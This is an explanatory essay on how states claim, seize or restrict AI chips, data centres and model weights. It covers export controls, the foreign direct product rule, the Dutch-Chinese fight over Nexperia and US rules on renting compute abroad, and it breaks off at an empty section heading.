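# Who may seize or control AI chips, data centres and model weights: how states compete for them

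## AI chips, data centres and model weights, and the states that have a claim on them

AI systems depend on three resources that states now compete to control or to keep from others. AI chips are processors designed for AI calculations. Data centres are the buildings where companies install those chips, often tens of thousands of them. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored as a file. Chips and data centres together supply compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. Many users own neither chips nor data centres and rent compute.

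More than one state can have a legal claim on the same item. A data centre stands on one state's territory, but its operator may come from another country and its chips may depend on technology from a third. Governments have increasingly pressed such claims since 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. States may be able to agree on who controls these resources, or each may take what it can reach before another does. Judging which will happen requires knowing what can be taken, where it is, and what each state can legally do about it.

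### What there is to hold

A chip is an object in one place at a time, so an official can count it, inspect it and require a licence to export it. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policy settled on chips largely for this reason, because a buyer's intentions are hard to measure, while processing power and the speed of the links between chips are numbers that an agency can write into a rule. Chips are also small enough to smuggle. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

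Whoever holds AI chips also needs replacements, because chips break. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The holder also needs the drivers and programming software that Nvidia writes and updates. According to *AI chips*, a data page from the research institute Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A state that seized a hall of chips and got no further deliveries would therefore have a smaller share of the world's compute every quarter, even if its machines still worked.

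An operator cannot move a data centre, which needs a grid connection, cooling and permits, all of which the host state can withdraw. A single site may hold a large share of a country's compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at just 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and one of the largest. The operator can remove the chips, but this takes time and transport. A host state that wants the compute as well as the building would have to act before the operator ships the chips out.

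"Taking" model weights is an awkward idea because they are information, and whoever copies the file has the whole model while the owner still has it too. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. DeepSeek published the weights, which makes R1 an open-weight model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, uses that term for weights that third parties can download, run and adapt without depending on the developer, and thinks it unlikely that any one state could contain such models by its own restrictions. Keeping weights secret protects a model only partly, because a rival can train a comparable model on its outputs, a technique known as distillation. But anyone who obtains weights still needs chips to run them, and the biggest models need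 a lot of chips.

Rented computing is a service in which the customer sends a job to somebody else's chips and gets the results back. If the provider closes the account, the customer loses access to the chips but keeps the results. If the job was to train a model, the result is a set of weights, which can be sent across a border as a file and which the provider can't cut off.

Governments have acted as though holding AI chips matters a great deal, but analysts disagree about how much it does. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, calls compute one of Washington's best levers because it is physical and comes from a narrow supply chain, whereas know-how spreads despite efforts to contain it. Gupta and Reddie object that compute is a poor proxy for danger. Chinese firms trained DeepSeek-R1 and other strong models on chips that complied with the export rules, and the Ukrainian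 military uses models with a few million parameters on modest hardware. Egan responds to the DeepSeek case by arguing that catching up takes less compute than leading. The compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months, but each advance at the frontier still takes more. She also cites DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that the company's problem had never been money but the chip bans. Both sides could be right, since the argument that compute matters is strongest for the largest general models and weak for small military ones.

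### One chip, from California to Malaysia

Take an Nvidia chip that ends up in a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait from Singapore.

Nvidia does much of its chip design in California. Design files count as technology under American export law, so the United States could block a chip before it is made by forbidding Nvidia to send the files to a foreign factory.

The factory needs lithography machines, which use light to project the chip design onto a silicon wafer. For the finest patterns it needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. The Dutch government can refuse to license their export. ASML ships no EUV machines to China, though it still ships some less advanced ones there, according to a CNBC report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. The Dutch licence covers the machine but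 not the chips made with it. Once a machine is in Taiwan, the Netherlands can still withhold spare parts, service engineers and further machines, but it has no comparable control over where the finished chips go.

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three inputs: the logic wafers from which TSMC cuts the processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging process TSMC uses to join the two. Trade data in SemiAnalysis' *Sample Chipbook* (2026) suggest that the use of South Korean high-bandwidth memory keeps growing. Taiwan can therefore block wafer production, packaging or exports, and South Korea can block chip production by withholding its memory. The United States also claims a veto under the foreign direct product rule, even over products that have never entered the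 country.

The packaged chip then goes into a server. Taiwanese manufacturers build many of these servers, and Mexico also has a large part in the trade. *Trade in AI-Related Products* finds that the two account for about half of all American trade in goods for AI infrastructure. Any state where a server is assembled or changes ships can hold it at customs. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the server makers Dell and Super Micro about who would end up with their machines, which had gone on to Malaysia. At Washington's request, Malaysia's trade minister promised to watch Nvidia shipments more closely (Taipei Times, 2025).

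Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, but this is an inference from the trade records, and no one has traced the individual servers.

Once the server is running in Johor, Malaysia has the most control over it. Its government can send in the police, cut the power or forbid re-export. The United States can no longer stop the delivery, but it can still press Nvidia to withhold replacements and software updates.

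China has tried to build its own chip supply chain, with limited success so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the figure could be around 1 percent by 2028. For now, several governments can still block large purchases of frontier chips.

### Where the compute is

The latest figures by country come from a dataset that Epoch AI released on 27 October 2026. Of all the AI compute supplied since 2022, 72 percent ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself, and about 18 percent in the rest of the world. Epoch's analysts work from customs records and add data on domestic production. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that this works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most of the world's supply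 appears in Taiwan's trade statistics.

The American share is rising. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investor newsletter that reproduces Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63 percent for 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent for 2025 and 78 percent for the first half of 2026. China has a larger share by number of chips, at 18 percent, but its chips are much weaker on average.

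Smuggling is the main reason to distrust the figure for China, because customs records list a chip's declared destination even if it is diverted elsewhere. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s) had been smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, which would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. An error as large as the top of that range would noticeably change China's share but still leave the United States far ahead.

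An older method, counting individual large computing clusters, gives similar results. The Carnegie Endowment reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, and Gomes cites a Chinese share of about 15 percent of cluster performance. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data in this series as a lower bound because they include only verifiable systems.

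Compute is scarce outside these two countries. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors that AI needs. That may change. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. They total almost 24 gigawatts, though announced projects are not always built.

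A country's share of AI compute depends on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. The figures above count them by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This is close to the American share by location, but the two figures do not cover the same chips, since these companies also run data centres in Europe, Asia and elsewhere. Counting by user would give a different result again because, according to Epoch AI, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

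### The grounds on which a state claims authority

Lawyers separate a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to legislate about events abroad but may not exercise their power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. A state can therefore forbid a sale in a foreign country, but without such a rule it cannot send its police there to seize the goods.

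Territory is the strongest basis for a claim because the host state has authority over everything within its borders, whoever owns it, and has officers there to enforce that authority.

Nationality gives a state authority over its own companies, including what they do abroad. Many rules assign a company the nationality of its ultimate parent, the firm at the top of the ownership chain. Companies often operate in the territory of a state other than their own. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record, for 47 countries and territories, which elements their companies supply and which are located in their territory. Swiss companies supply nine elements, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies supply one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither company nationality nor location by itself establishes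 government control.

The origin of the technology is a newer and more contested ground for a claim. In 1982 the United States tried to stop equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline by extending its controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. The European Community protested that this broke international law. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver goods meant for the Soviet Union despite the American ban, and the United States lifted the measures that November. It still bases controls on the origin of technology, and now applies them to chips on a far larger scale.

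Finally, a state may claim authority over conduct abroad on the basis that it does substantial harm within the state's borders, an argument familiar from competition law. With AI, the harm might be a cyberattack by a model trained or run in another country.

For example, a Singaporean company might own the chips in a rack in Johor and run the data centre, while a Chinese developer rents the chips.

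- Malaysia has authority by territory, and can seize the rack.
- Singapore has authority over the operator by nationality, and can give orders to its directors or freeze its accounts at home.
- The United States claims authority by the origin of the chips. It can penalise the operator and cut it off from further supplies.
- China has authority over the developer by nationality, and can order it to stop renting or to bring the weights home.
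- A state that suffers an attack by the developer's model can claim authority by effects.

If Malaysia orders the operator to keep the service running and the United States orders it to stop, the company cannot obey both. If the operator were an American cloud company, as in much of Europe, rather than a Singaporean one, the United States would have a claim by nationality as well as by origin.

### The foreign direct product rule

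The American claim based on origin rests mainly on section 734.9 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Commerce Department administers. This section extends American export controls to goods made abroad and consists of two tests.

One test looks at how somebody made the item. It must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or else come from a plant in which a major component is itself such a product. The other test looks at where the item is going and who is involved: a listed country, a listed company, or in some versions a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. An item that meets both tests falls under American export law even if it contains no American part and never passes through the United States. (A separate "de minimis" rule covers foreign goods by the value of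 the American parts in them, usually above 25 percent.)

The version for AI chips dates from October 2022 and applies to chips above certain performance limits. BIS now measures performance as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, above the main limit of 4,800.

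In practice, the production test covers nearly every advanced chip, because the leading factories all use American design software and American tools. In 2020, BIS applied a version of the rule to chips made for Huawei, a Chinese company. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that made Huawei's chips in Taiwan, stopped shipping to it that September.

BIS had no officers in TSMC's factories, but it could enforce the rule by threatening fines and, worse for a chipmaker, the loss of American tools and software. The rule's greatest weakness is that it works only while manufacturers need American technology. Each time BIS uses the rule, it gives manufacturers and their governments another reason to look for substitutes.

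### The acts by which states take or restrict

News reports use "seize" for almost anything a government does to a company's property. The legal acts differ in what the owner loses.

- Seizure: a state or court takes from the holder the possession of an item or the power to dispose of it, as when customs officers impound a crate of chips.
- Requisition: the state takes the use of an item, typically in a war or emergency and against payment, and the owner keeps the title.
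- Expropriation: the state takes the ownership itself, for which international law requires a public purpose and compensation.
- Asset freeze: the owner keeps the title but may not sell or transfer the item until the state lifts the order (by the wide definition above, this is a seizure too).
- Export licence: the state makes the sending of an item abroad depend on its permission, and a refusal leaves the owner in possession on the wrong side of a border.
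- Forced sale: the state orders the owner to sell, often to a buyer that it approves, and the owner receives the price.

States developed these acts for land, ships, goods and bank accounts, and they suit chips and buildings well enough. They are harder to apply to rented computing because the customer has nothing to impound, but a state can order the provider to close the customer's account, or can requisition the machine time without moving the chips. They are hardest to apply to model weights, because a company that hands over the file under a court order can still have a copy. To expropriate a model fully, a state would have to make the owner delete every other copy and verify that it had done so.

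## The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia makes basic chips, not AI chips. Carmakers need them for headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). The case still matters for AI chips because two states have claimed power over the company since September 2025, and each has gained control of a different part of it. The legal powers they used do not depend on how fast a chip is.

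Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and grew out of Philips's chip division. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech holds the shares through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

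Vincent Karremans, then the Dutch minister of economic affairs, described Nexperia's production chain in a November 2025 letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). Nexperia makes its silicon wafers mostly in Germany and Britain. It ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, then package and test the chips. The Asian plants have nothing to package without the European wafers, and carmakers can't use uncut wafers. Most of the factories are outside the Netherlands, so the Dutch claim on Nexperia rests mainly on the company being based there.

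### The American rule on affiliates

The Dutch acted one day after the United States changed its export rules. Under American export law, suppliers need a licence to provide goods, software or technology to foreign companies on the BIS Entity List. BIS added Wingtech to the list in December 2024 but did not list Nexperia. Before the change, a legally separate subsidiary could keep buying unless BIS had listed it by name, so a listed company could get round the restrictions by trading through its affiliates. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) gives this loophole as the reason for the change.

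On 29 September 2025 BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions, with immediate effect, to foreign companies in which listed parties own 50 per cent or more (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025). Direct and indirect stakes both count, and the stakes of different listed parties are added together (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). For example, if two listed companies own 30 and 25 per cent of a third, the rule covers the third. Nexperia was a simpler case because Wingtech owned all of it.

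The rule depends only on ownership, whereas other laws test for control by votes or by the location of a headquarters. A Dutch court could take away Wingtech's votes, but on the face of it Nexperia would still fall under the rule as long as Wingtech owned the shares. In November 2025, a month after a court took away those votes, the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) was still describing talks to secure an exemption for Nexperia.

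Nexperia had been discussing economic-security concerns with the ministry since late 2023. According to *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025), Zhang resisted changes that would have let the company qualify as fully Dutch and so escape the new American restrictions.

Karremans denied that Washington had asked the Dutch to step in. He told parliament in October, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), that he had issued the order without instruction from, or consultation with, any other country. The timing doesn't disprove this, because the rule gave Zhang a reason to move assets out of Nexperia and gave the ministry a reason to stop him, whether or not any American official contacted it. There is also slight evidence that the ministry had begun earlier. The Staatscourant's *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende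 ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025) names the officials who supervise such orders and backdates their appointment to 1 August, though that date may have a purely administrative explanation.

### What the 1952 Act allows

Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had invoked since 1952. It dates from the early Cold War, and parliament has amended it since. The original text, in the Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), lets any minister give orders to whoever owns, possesses or uses a good, if the minister judges this necessary to keep goods available in war, under threat of war or in related exceptional circumstances. The minister may:

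- forbid changes to the good, its location or its use without written permission;
- order specific changes;
- forbid anyone to consume or process the good without written permission;
- require the holder to maintain it.

The Act defines "goods" broadly, to include land, buildings and movable things, whether physical or intangible. On its wording, it therefore covers patents and might cover a file of model weights. An order may also require someone to act outside the Netherlands. The state must compensate holders for the damage they suffer. Under the 1952 text, anyone who deliberately disobeyed an order faced up to two years in prison. But the listed powers do not include taking ownership, dismissing a director or selling the company.

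The order of 30 September applied for at most one year. It barred Nexperia from making significant changes to its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026), and let Karremans block decisions that might harm the company's production, know-how or continuity. Ordinary production and exports were to continue.

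Karremans told parliament that he issued the order because Zhang was moving production equipment, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang controlled outside the Nexperia group. He wrote that there were also plans to close or shrink the European sites once the transfer had gone far enough, and that without the order, European wafer production would soon have disappeared. Outsiders can't check that forecast because much of the evidence is confidential, though Karremans offered to brief members of parliament behind closed doors.

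The order faces two legal objections. The first is that the Act concerns war and similar emergencies, while the Netherlands was dealing with a chief executive whom it accused of stripping a company. The government says it acted to keep Nexperia's production available for a future emergency. The second, from the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), is that the Act does not spell out the powers Karremans claimed, including a power to reverse company decisions. The Act also contains no criteria for using them, which seems to leave the minister a lot of discretion.

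Karremans also said that the order was not a takeover and that reports of the Netherlands taking control of Nexperia were wrong. The company did keep its owner, and the ministry did not run it. But a minister who can forbid a company to move its machines or transfer its patents has much of the control over them, even if he never uses the veto.

### A Dutch court suspends Zhang and China stops the exports

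On 1 October, the day after the order, several Nexperia directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies. They asked it to open an inquiry into the management. In rulings of 7, 8 and 13 October, which Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* summarises, the court found good reason to doubt that Zhang was running Nexperia properly. It suspended him, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the shares to an independent administrator. Its provisional grounds included conflicts of interest, self-enrichment, risks to the group's finances and attempts to improperly dismiss employees and fellow directors. Stefan Tilger, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

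The Chinese government responded to the Dutch order on 4 October, before the Dutch public learned of the order through a leak on 12 October. It imposed an export control that required Nexperia's Chinese sites to get a licence to deliver to customers. Licences were slow and uncertain. Customers ran short of chips, carmakers rushed to find other suppliers, and some companies had to halt production. Nexperia's plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept delivering but could not prevent the shortage.

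That month the Chinese units also stopped following instructions from Nijmegen, and Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and of opening unauthorised bank accounts, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) recounts. No government had formally ordered the units to disobey. The Amsterdam court had replaced the parent company's management, but it could not make managers in China obey the new one.

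### The bargain of November 2025

The dispute eased through talks between the United States and China, in which the Netherlands had only a small part. On 1 November the two countries announced a trade deal that covered Nexperia's exports among many other things. Companies could apply for exemptions from the Chinese export control. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November. The Dutch government, whose order had set off the dispute, wrote that it had "taken note" of the deal.

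Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. His reasons were that China seemed to be granting export permits and that Nexperia no longer showed signs of the conduct that had worried him. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or know-how between its sites. A member of the small Volt party complained in the Tweede Kamer that Karremans had told a newspaper he would do it all again and then backed down within a week. The member accepted that the government had needed to intervene, but called the execution messy and asked whether the Act would have been enough without the court.

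The Dutch government maintains that the order and the court case are legally separate, and the court agrees. In practice they supported each other. The state joined the court case to explain its order, and Karremans wrote that the court's measures strengthened his confidence that he could suspend it. By November he could suspend the order, as China wanted, while an independent administrator still held Wingtech's votes. To Beijing this must have looked like a partial concession, and China's commerce ministry still calls the court's ruling a key obstacle to a settlement.

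The American half of the bargain is also temporary. In September 2026 the United States and China extended their truce to 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then postponed the Affiliates Rule to the same date without changing its content. Unless the bureau acts again, the rule will return in January. Nexperia would then have the same problem it had in September 2025, because Wingtech still owns it.

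### The inquiry

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. According to its summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the chamber found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. It also saw indications that Zhang, under threat of sanctions, had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation, broken off agreements with the ministry and reduced the powers of European managers.

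The court expressly gave no opinion on whether Karremans had been right to intervene. Two investigators will report on what happened, and only then can the court decide whether there was mismanagement and order permanent measures, such as dismissing directors or annulling decisions. It said such investigations often take more than six months. It reasoned that, in the meantime, Nexperia needed calm and managers who did not have to fight its shareholder. Wingtech regretted that the court had not restored its rights.

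The dispute continued in March, when Chinese staff lost access to their company accounts. The Chinese units built their own information systems and linked them to major customers. Wingtech then took the dispute to a Chinese court.

### Dongguan against Amsterdam

In May 2026 Wingtech and Yuching sued Nexperia, its holding company, its equipment arm ITEC and three executives, including Tilger, in the Intermediate People's Court of Dongguan, in southern China. Wingtech wants about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and control of Nexperia back. It accuses the defendants of carrying out, or helping to carry out, "discriminatory restrictive measures" by the Netherlands. The wording closely follows Article 12 of China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies sue over such conduct. The Chinese court may hold the three executives liable for running a Dutch company under a Dutch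 court's supervision.

The case has not gone to trial, but in August the court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets. The freeze covers Nexperia's and ITEC's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries and runs until August 2029. Wingtech owns Nexperia, which owns most of the frozen stakes, so Wingtech has in effect blocked its own subsidiary's property, because it no longer decides what the subsidiary does. Nexperia replied that the freeze concerned only units that already operated outside its governance, and that its daily business was unaffected. That may be true, but according to Tom's Hardware, the freeze also prevents anyone from completing a settlement that divides the Chinese business before August 2029, unless the Dongguan court first suspends it.

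Wingtech has used Dutch courts too. In September a court in Arnhem allowed it to question Nexperia directors under oath, but only about the repayment of a loan (Nieuws.nl, *Nexperia-eigenaar mag bestuurders onder ede verhoren*, 2026).

In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia units in Amsterdam for $2 billion in damages. It alleges that they broke internal agreements and built a separate supply chain in China to compete with it. Wingtech called the allegations unilateral assertions and said it had not yet received a summons.

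On 2 November the Dongguan court forbade six respondents to sell, transfer or dilute shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries, or to dispose of certain patents and other assets. The fine for disobeying is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) a day, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026). A year of fines would total about $5.5 million, which is little for a company of this size. The order may do more to deter buyers, because Wingtech has warned that anyone who helps violate the court's measures may face liability in China.

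The Enterprise Chamber responded on 11 November by ordering Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, to withdraw claims it had filed in Dongguan in May, and not to enforce that month's Dongguan order. Penalties can reach 300 million euros, slightly more than the value of the stakes the Chinese court had frozen.

An order of this kind is called an anti-suit injunction. A Dutch court can order a party to drop a case in China, though it can't order the Chinese court to do so, and can fine the party for refusing. This works if the party has assets within the Dutch court's reach. Wingtech does, because a Dutch administrator holds its shares in Nexperia.

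Wingtech said it would appeal. According to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), it argues that the order exceeds the Dutch court's jurisdiction, that no Chinese court can recognise it, and that the Dongguan measures remain in force. Many European lawyers would have some sympathy with the jurisdiction argument. In *Turner v Grovit* (2004), the European Court of Justice forbade courts in EU states to issue such orders against proceedings in other EU states, but the ban does not cover proceedings in China. Chinese courts have also issued such orders. In 2020 the Supreme People's Court barred Conversant, a patent-licensing company, from enforcing a German judgment against Huawei, with a fine of a million yuan for each day it disobeyed. The European Union later challenged China's use of these orders at the World Trade Organization.

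If both sets of measures stand, Wingtech must give up under the Amsterdam measures what it has won in Dongguan, and Nexperia's managers must not interfere with assets that the Amsterdam court wants them to manage. When the Canadian telecoms company Nortel collapsed, courts in several countries managed to divide the proceeds of its assets, but those claimants all wanted money, whereas the two sides in this dispute want control of a company that is still operating.

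### Is it expropriation?

In its early November filing, Wingtech accused the court-appointed managers of "an expropriation of Wingtech's legitimate investment". It was responding to a plan to split the company into what it calls two circles. Wingtech would keep the Chinese business, and outside investors would get a majority of the rest. Wingtech says the managers never seriously considered restoring its majority and that they discriminate against Chinese investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the managers deny planning to divide Nexperia but are asking investors about a majority or minority stake. Nexperia said on 12 November that nobody had decided to reduce Wingtech's share.

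The Enterprise Chamber had addressed the charge of expropriation in February, explaining that the shares remain Yuching's property and that the transfer is temporary and removes only the majority of votes. Yuching keeps one share so that it can attend shareholder meetings and get information. By this account, the court has seized the shares, in the sense that Yuching can't vote or sell them, but has not expropriated them.

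International law may classify the intervention differently. A 2001 treaty between China and the Netherlands protects each country's investors against expropriation and measures with an equivalent effect, unless the state acts in the public interest, follows due process, doesn't discriminate and pays compensation. An investor can take a claim to international arbitrators, who would decide it instead of the courts in Amsterdam or Dongguan.

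In *Tippetts* (1984), a case with facts close to Nexperia's, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal considered an engineering firm for which Iran had appointed a temporary manager. It held that taking control of a property does not automatically amount to taking the property, but does if the owner loses the basic rights of ownership and the loss is more than fleeting. A state can face such a claim even when a judge made the decision. In *Saipem v Bangladesh* (2009), arbitrators found that the acts of Bangladeshi courts had amounted to expropriation.

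Wingtech would have a decent argument that it suffered a loss. By November 2026 it had been without its voting rights in Nexperia for 13 months. Its revenue in the first nine months of the year had fallen by 93 per cent, and its auditor could not verify 57 per cent of its assets, most of them in Nexperia units that Wingtech cannot access. The Netherlands could reply that Wingtech still owns everything it bought, and that the court applied ordinary company law, which protects a company against its own directors whatever their nationality. It could add that the government's order targeted Zhang's conduct, not his nationality.

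A finding of mismanagement would considerably strengthen the Dutch case. If the investigators find none, it would be hard to explain why Wingtech was kept from controlling the company for so long. If the managers sell a majority stake against Wingtech's will, the Netherlands could no longer say that the measure was temporary and left the owner its property. Even if Wingtech won a treaty claim, it would probably receive money from the Dutch state rather than get the company back.

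### Which state held which part

| Part of Nexperia | The Netherlands | China |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the Dutch parent | An administrator holds all but one | Its court has forbidden their sale but can't stop a transfer in the Netherlands |
| Head office and top management | The court suspended Zhang and chose a director | Its court can hear claims against the executives and act on their assets in China |
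| Wafer plants in Germany and Britain | Reach them only through the company's management | No direct hold |
| Packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines | Reach them only through the company's management | No direct hold |
| Packaging plants in China | No working hold, since the units ignore Nijmegen | Hold them by territory and through export licences |
| Stakes in the Chinese subsidiaries | Dutch companies own them on paper | Its court has frozen them until August 2029 |
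| Patents and know-how | Could block transfers, but not erase what staff in China already know | Its court has forbidden the disposal of certain rights |

The Dutch intervention took effect at Nexperia's factories outside China only because managers there kept taking orders from the head office in Nijmegen. Managers in China stopped doing so, and Nexperia then had hardly any power over its units there, even though it owned them. A cloud company with its head office in one country and its data centres in another could split in the same way, because new directors at the head office can't run a data centre if the local staff and the host state refuse to cooperate.

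Neither state gained control of the whole production chain, which at first gave both a reason to settle. Karremans wanted to preserve this mutual dependence because he thought it made supplies to Europe more secure, but the dispute has been reducing it. Nexperia's Chinese units are qualifying domestic wafer suppliers and already make chips on 12-inch wafers. Nexperia announced that it would expand capacity at its other plants during 2026, according to All About Industries' *State intervention paused*.

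## The American rule on computing rented abroad

At Nexperia, two states fought over shares, factories and export papers. A state can also try to decide whom a foreign data centre may serve, without controlling any of these. The United States has claimed this power since November 2026, under a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in third countries when American law kept them from buying those chips. Chinese companies had done this for years.

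The restriction on sales already applied to Chinese companies outside China. Since 17 November 2023 BIS has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company operates. Exporters later became unsure whether this still applied to foreign subsidiaries, and BIS confirmed that it did in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, therefore needed a licence to buy H100s for a data centre in Johor, but a Malaysian operator could buy the same chips without one and rent them to ByteDance.

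The gap came from a reading of the word "export" that predates the training of large language models. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity falls outside the export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It confirmed this in 2014.

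Chinese companies seem to have rented computing abroad on a large scale. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast of January 2025, that ByteDance was a top customer of several American clouds. He estimated that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese firms. Trade figures are consistent with his estimate. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten chip importers as demand fell in China.

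### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried to solve this by limiting how much compute most countries could import. Its AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy effectively nothing. Every other country, including India, Israel and Poland, had a national cap of about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

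Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) per customer per year needed no licence. A company from a middle-tier country could also apply for vetting, and Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) that one that passed could get more than six times its whole country's allowance. The law firm compared the system to Allied rationing in the First World War.

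The rule would also have required exporters to get a licence before sending most countries the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) if its training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 would need about six months to do that many at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

BIS never enforced the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would drop it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American partners. BIS complained that the rule would have demoted dozens of friendly countries to a second tier.

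The Bureau of Industry and Security did not replace the AI Diffusion Rule for 18 months after rescinding it, and ordinary commercial renting of computing continued. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the bureau warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for weapons and military-intelligence uses, and that a foreign company training such models could be added to the Entity List.

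The rule of November 2026 formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and the export category for model weights. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without it, BIS would have little authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a Malaysian operator installs in Johor. Because the weights category is gone, the new rule does not stop a Chinese company from sending a model trained abroad to China, so it has to prevent the training.

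### Section 744.24, step by step

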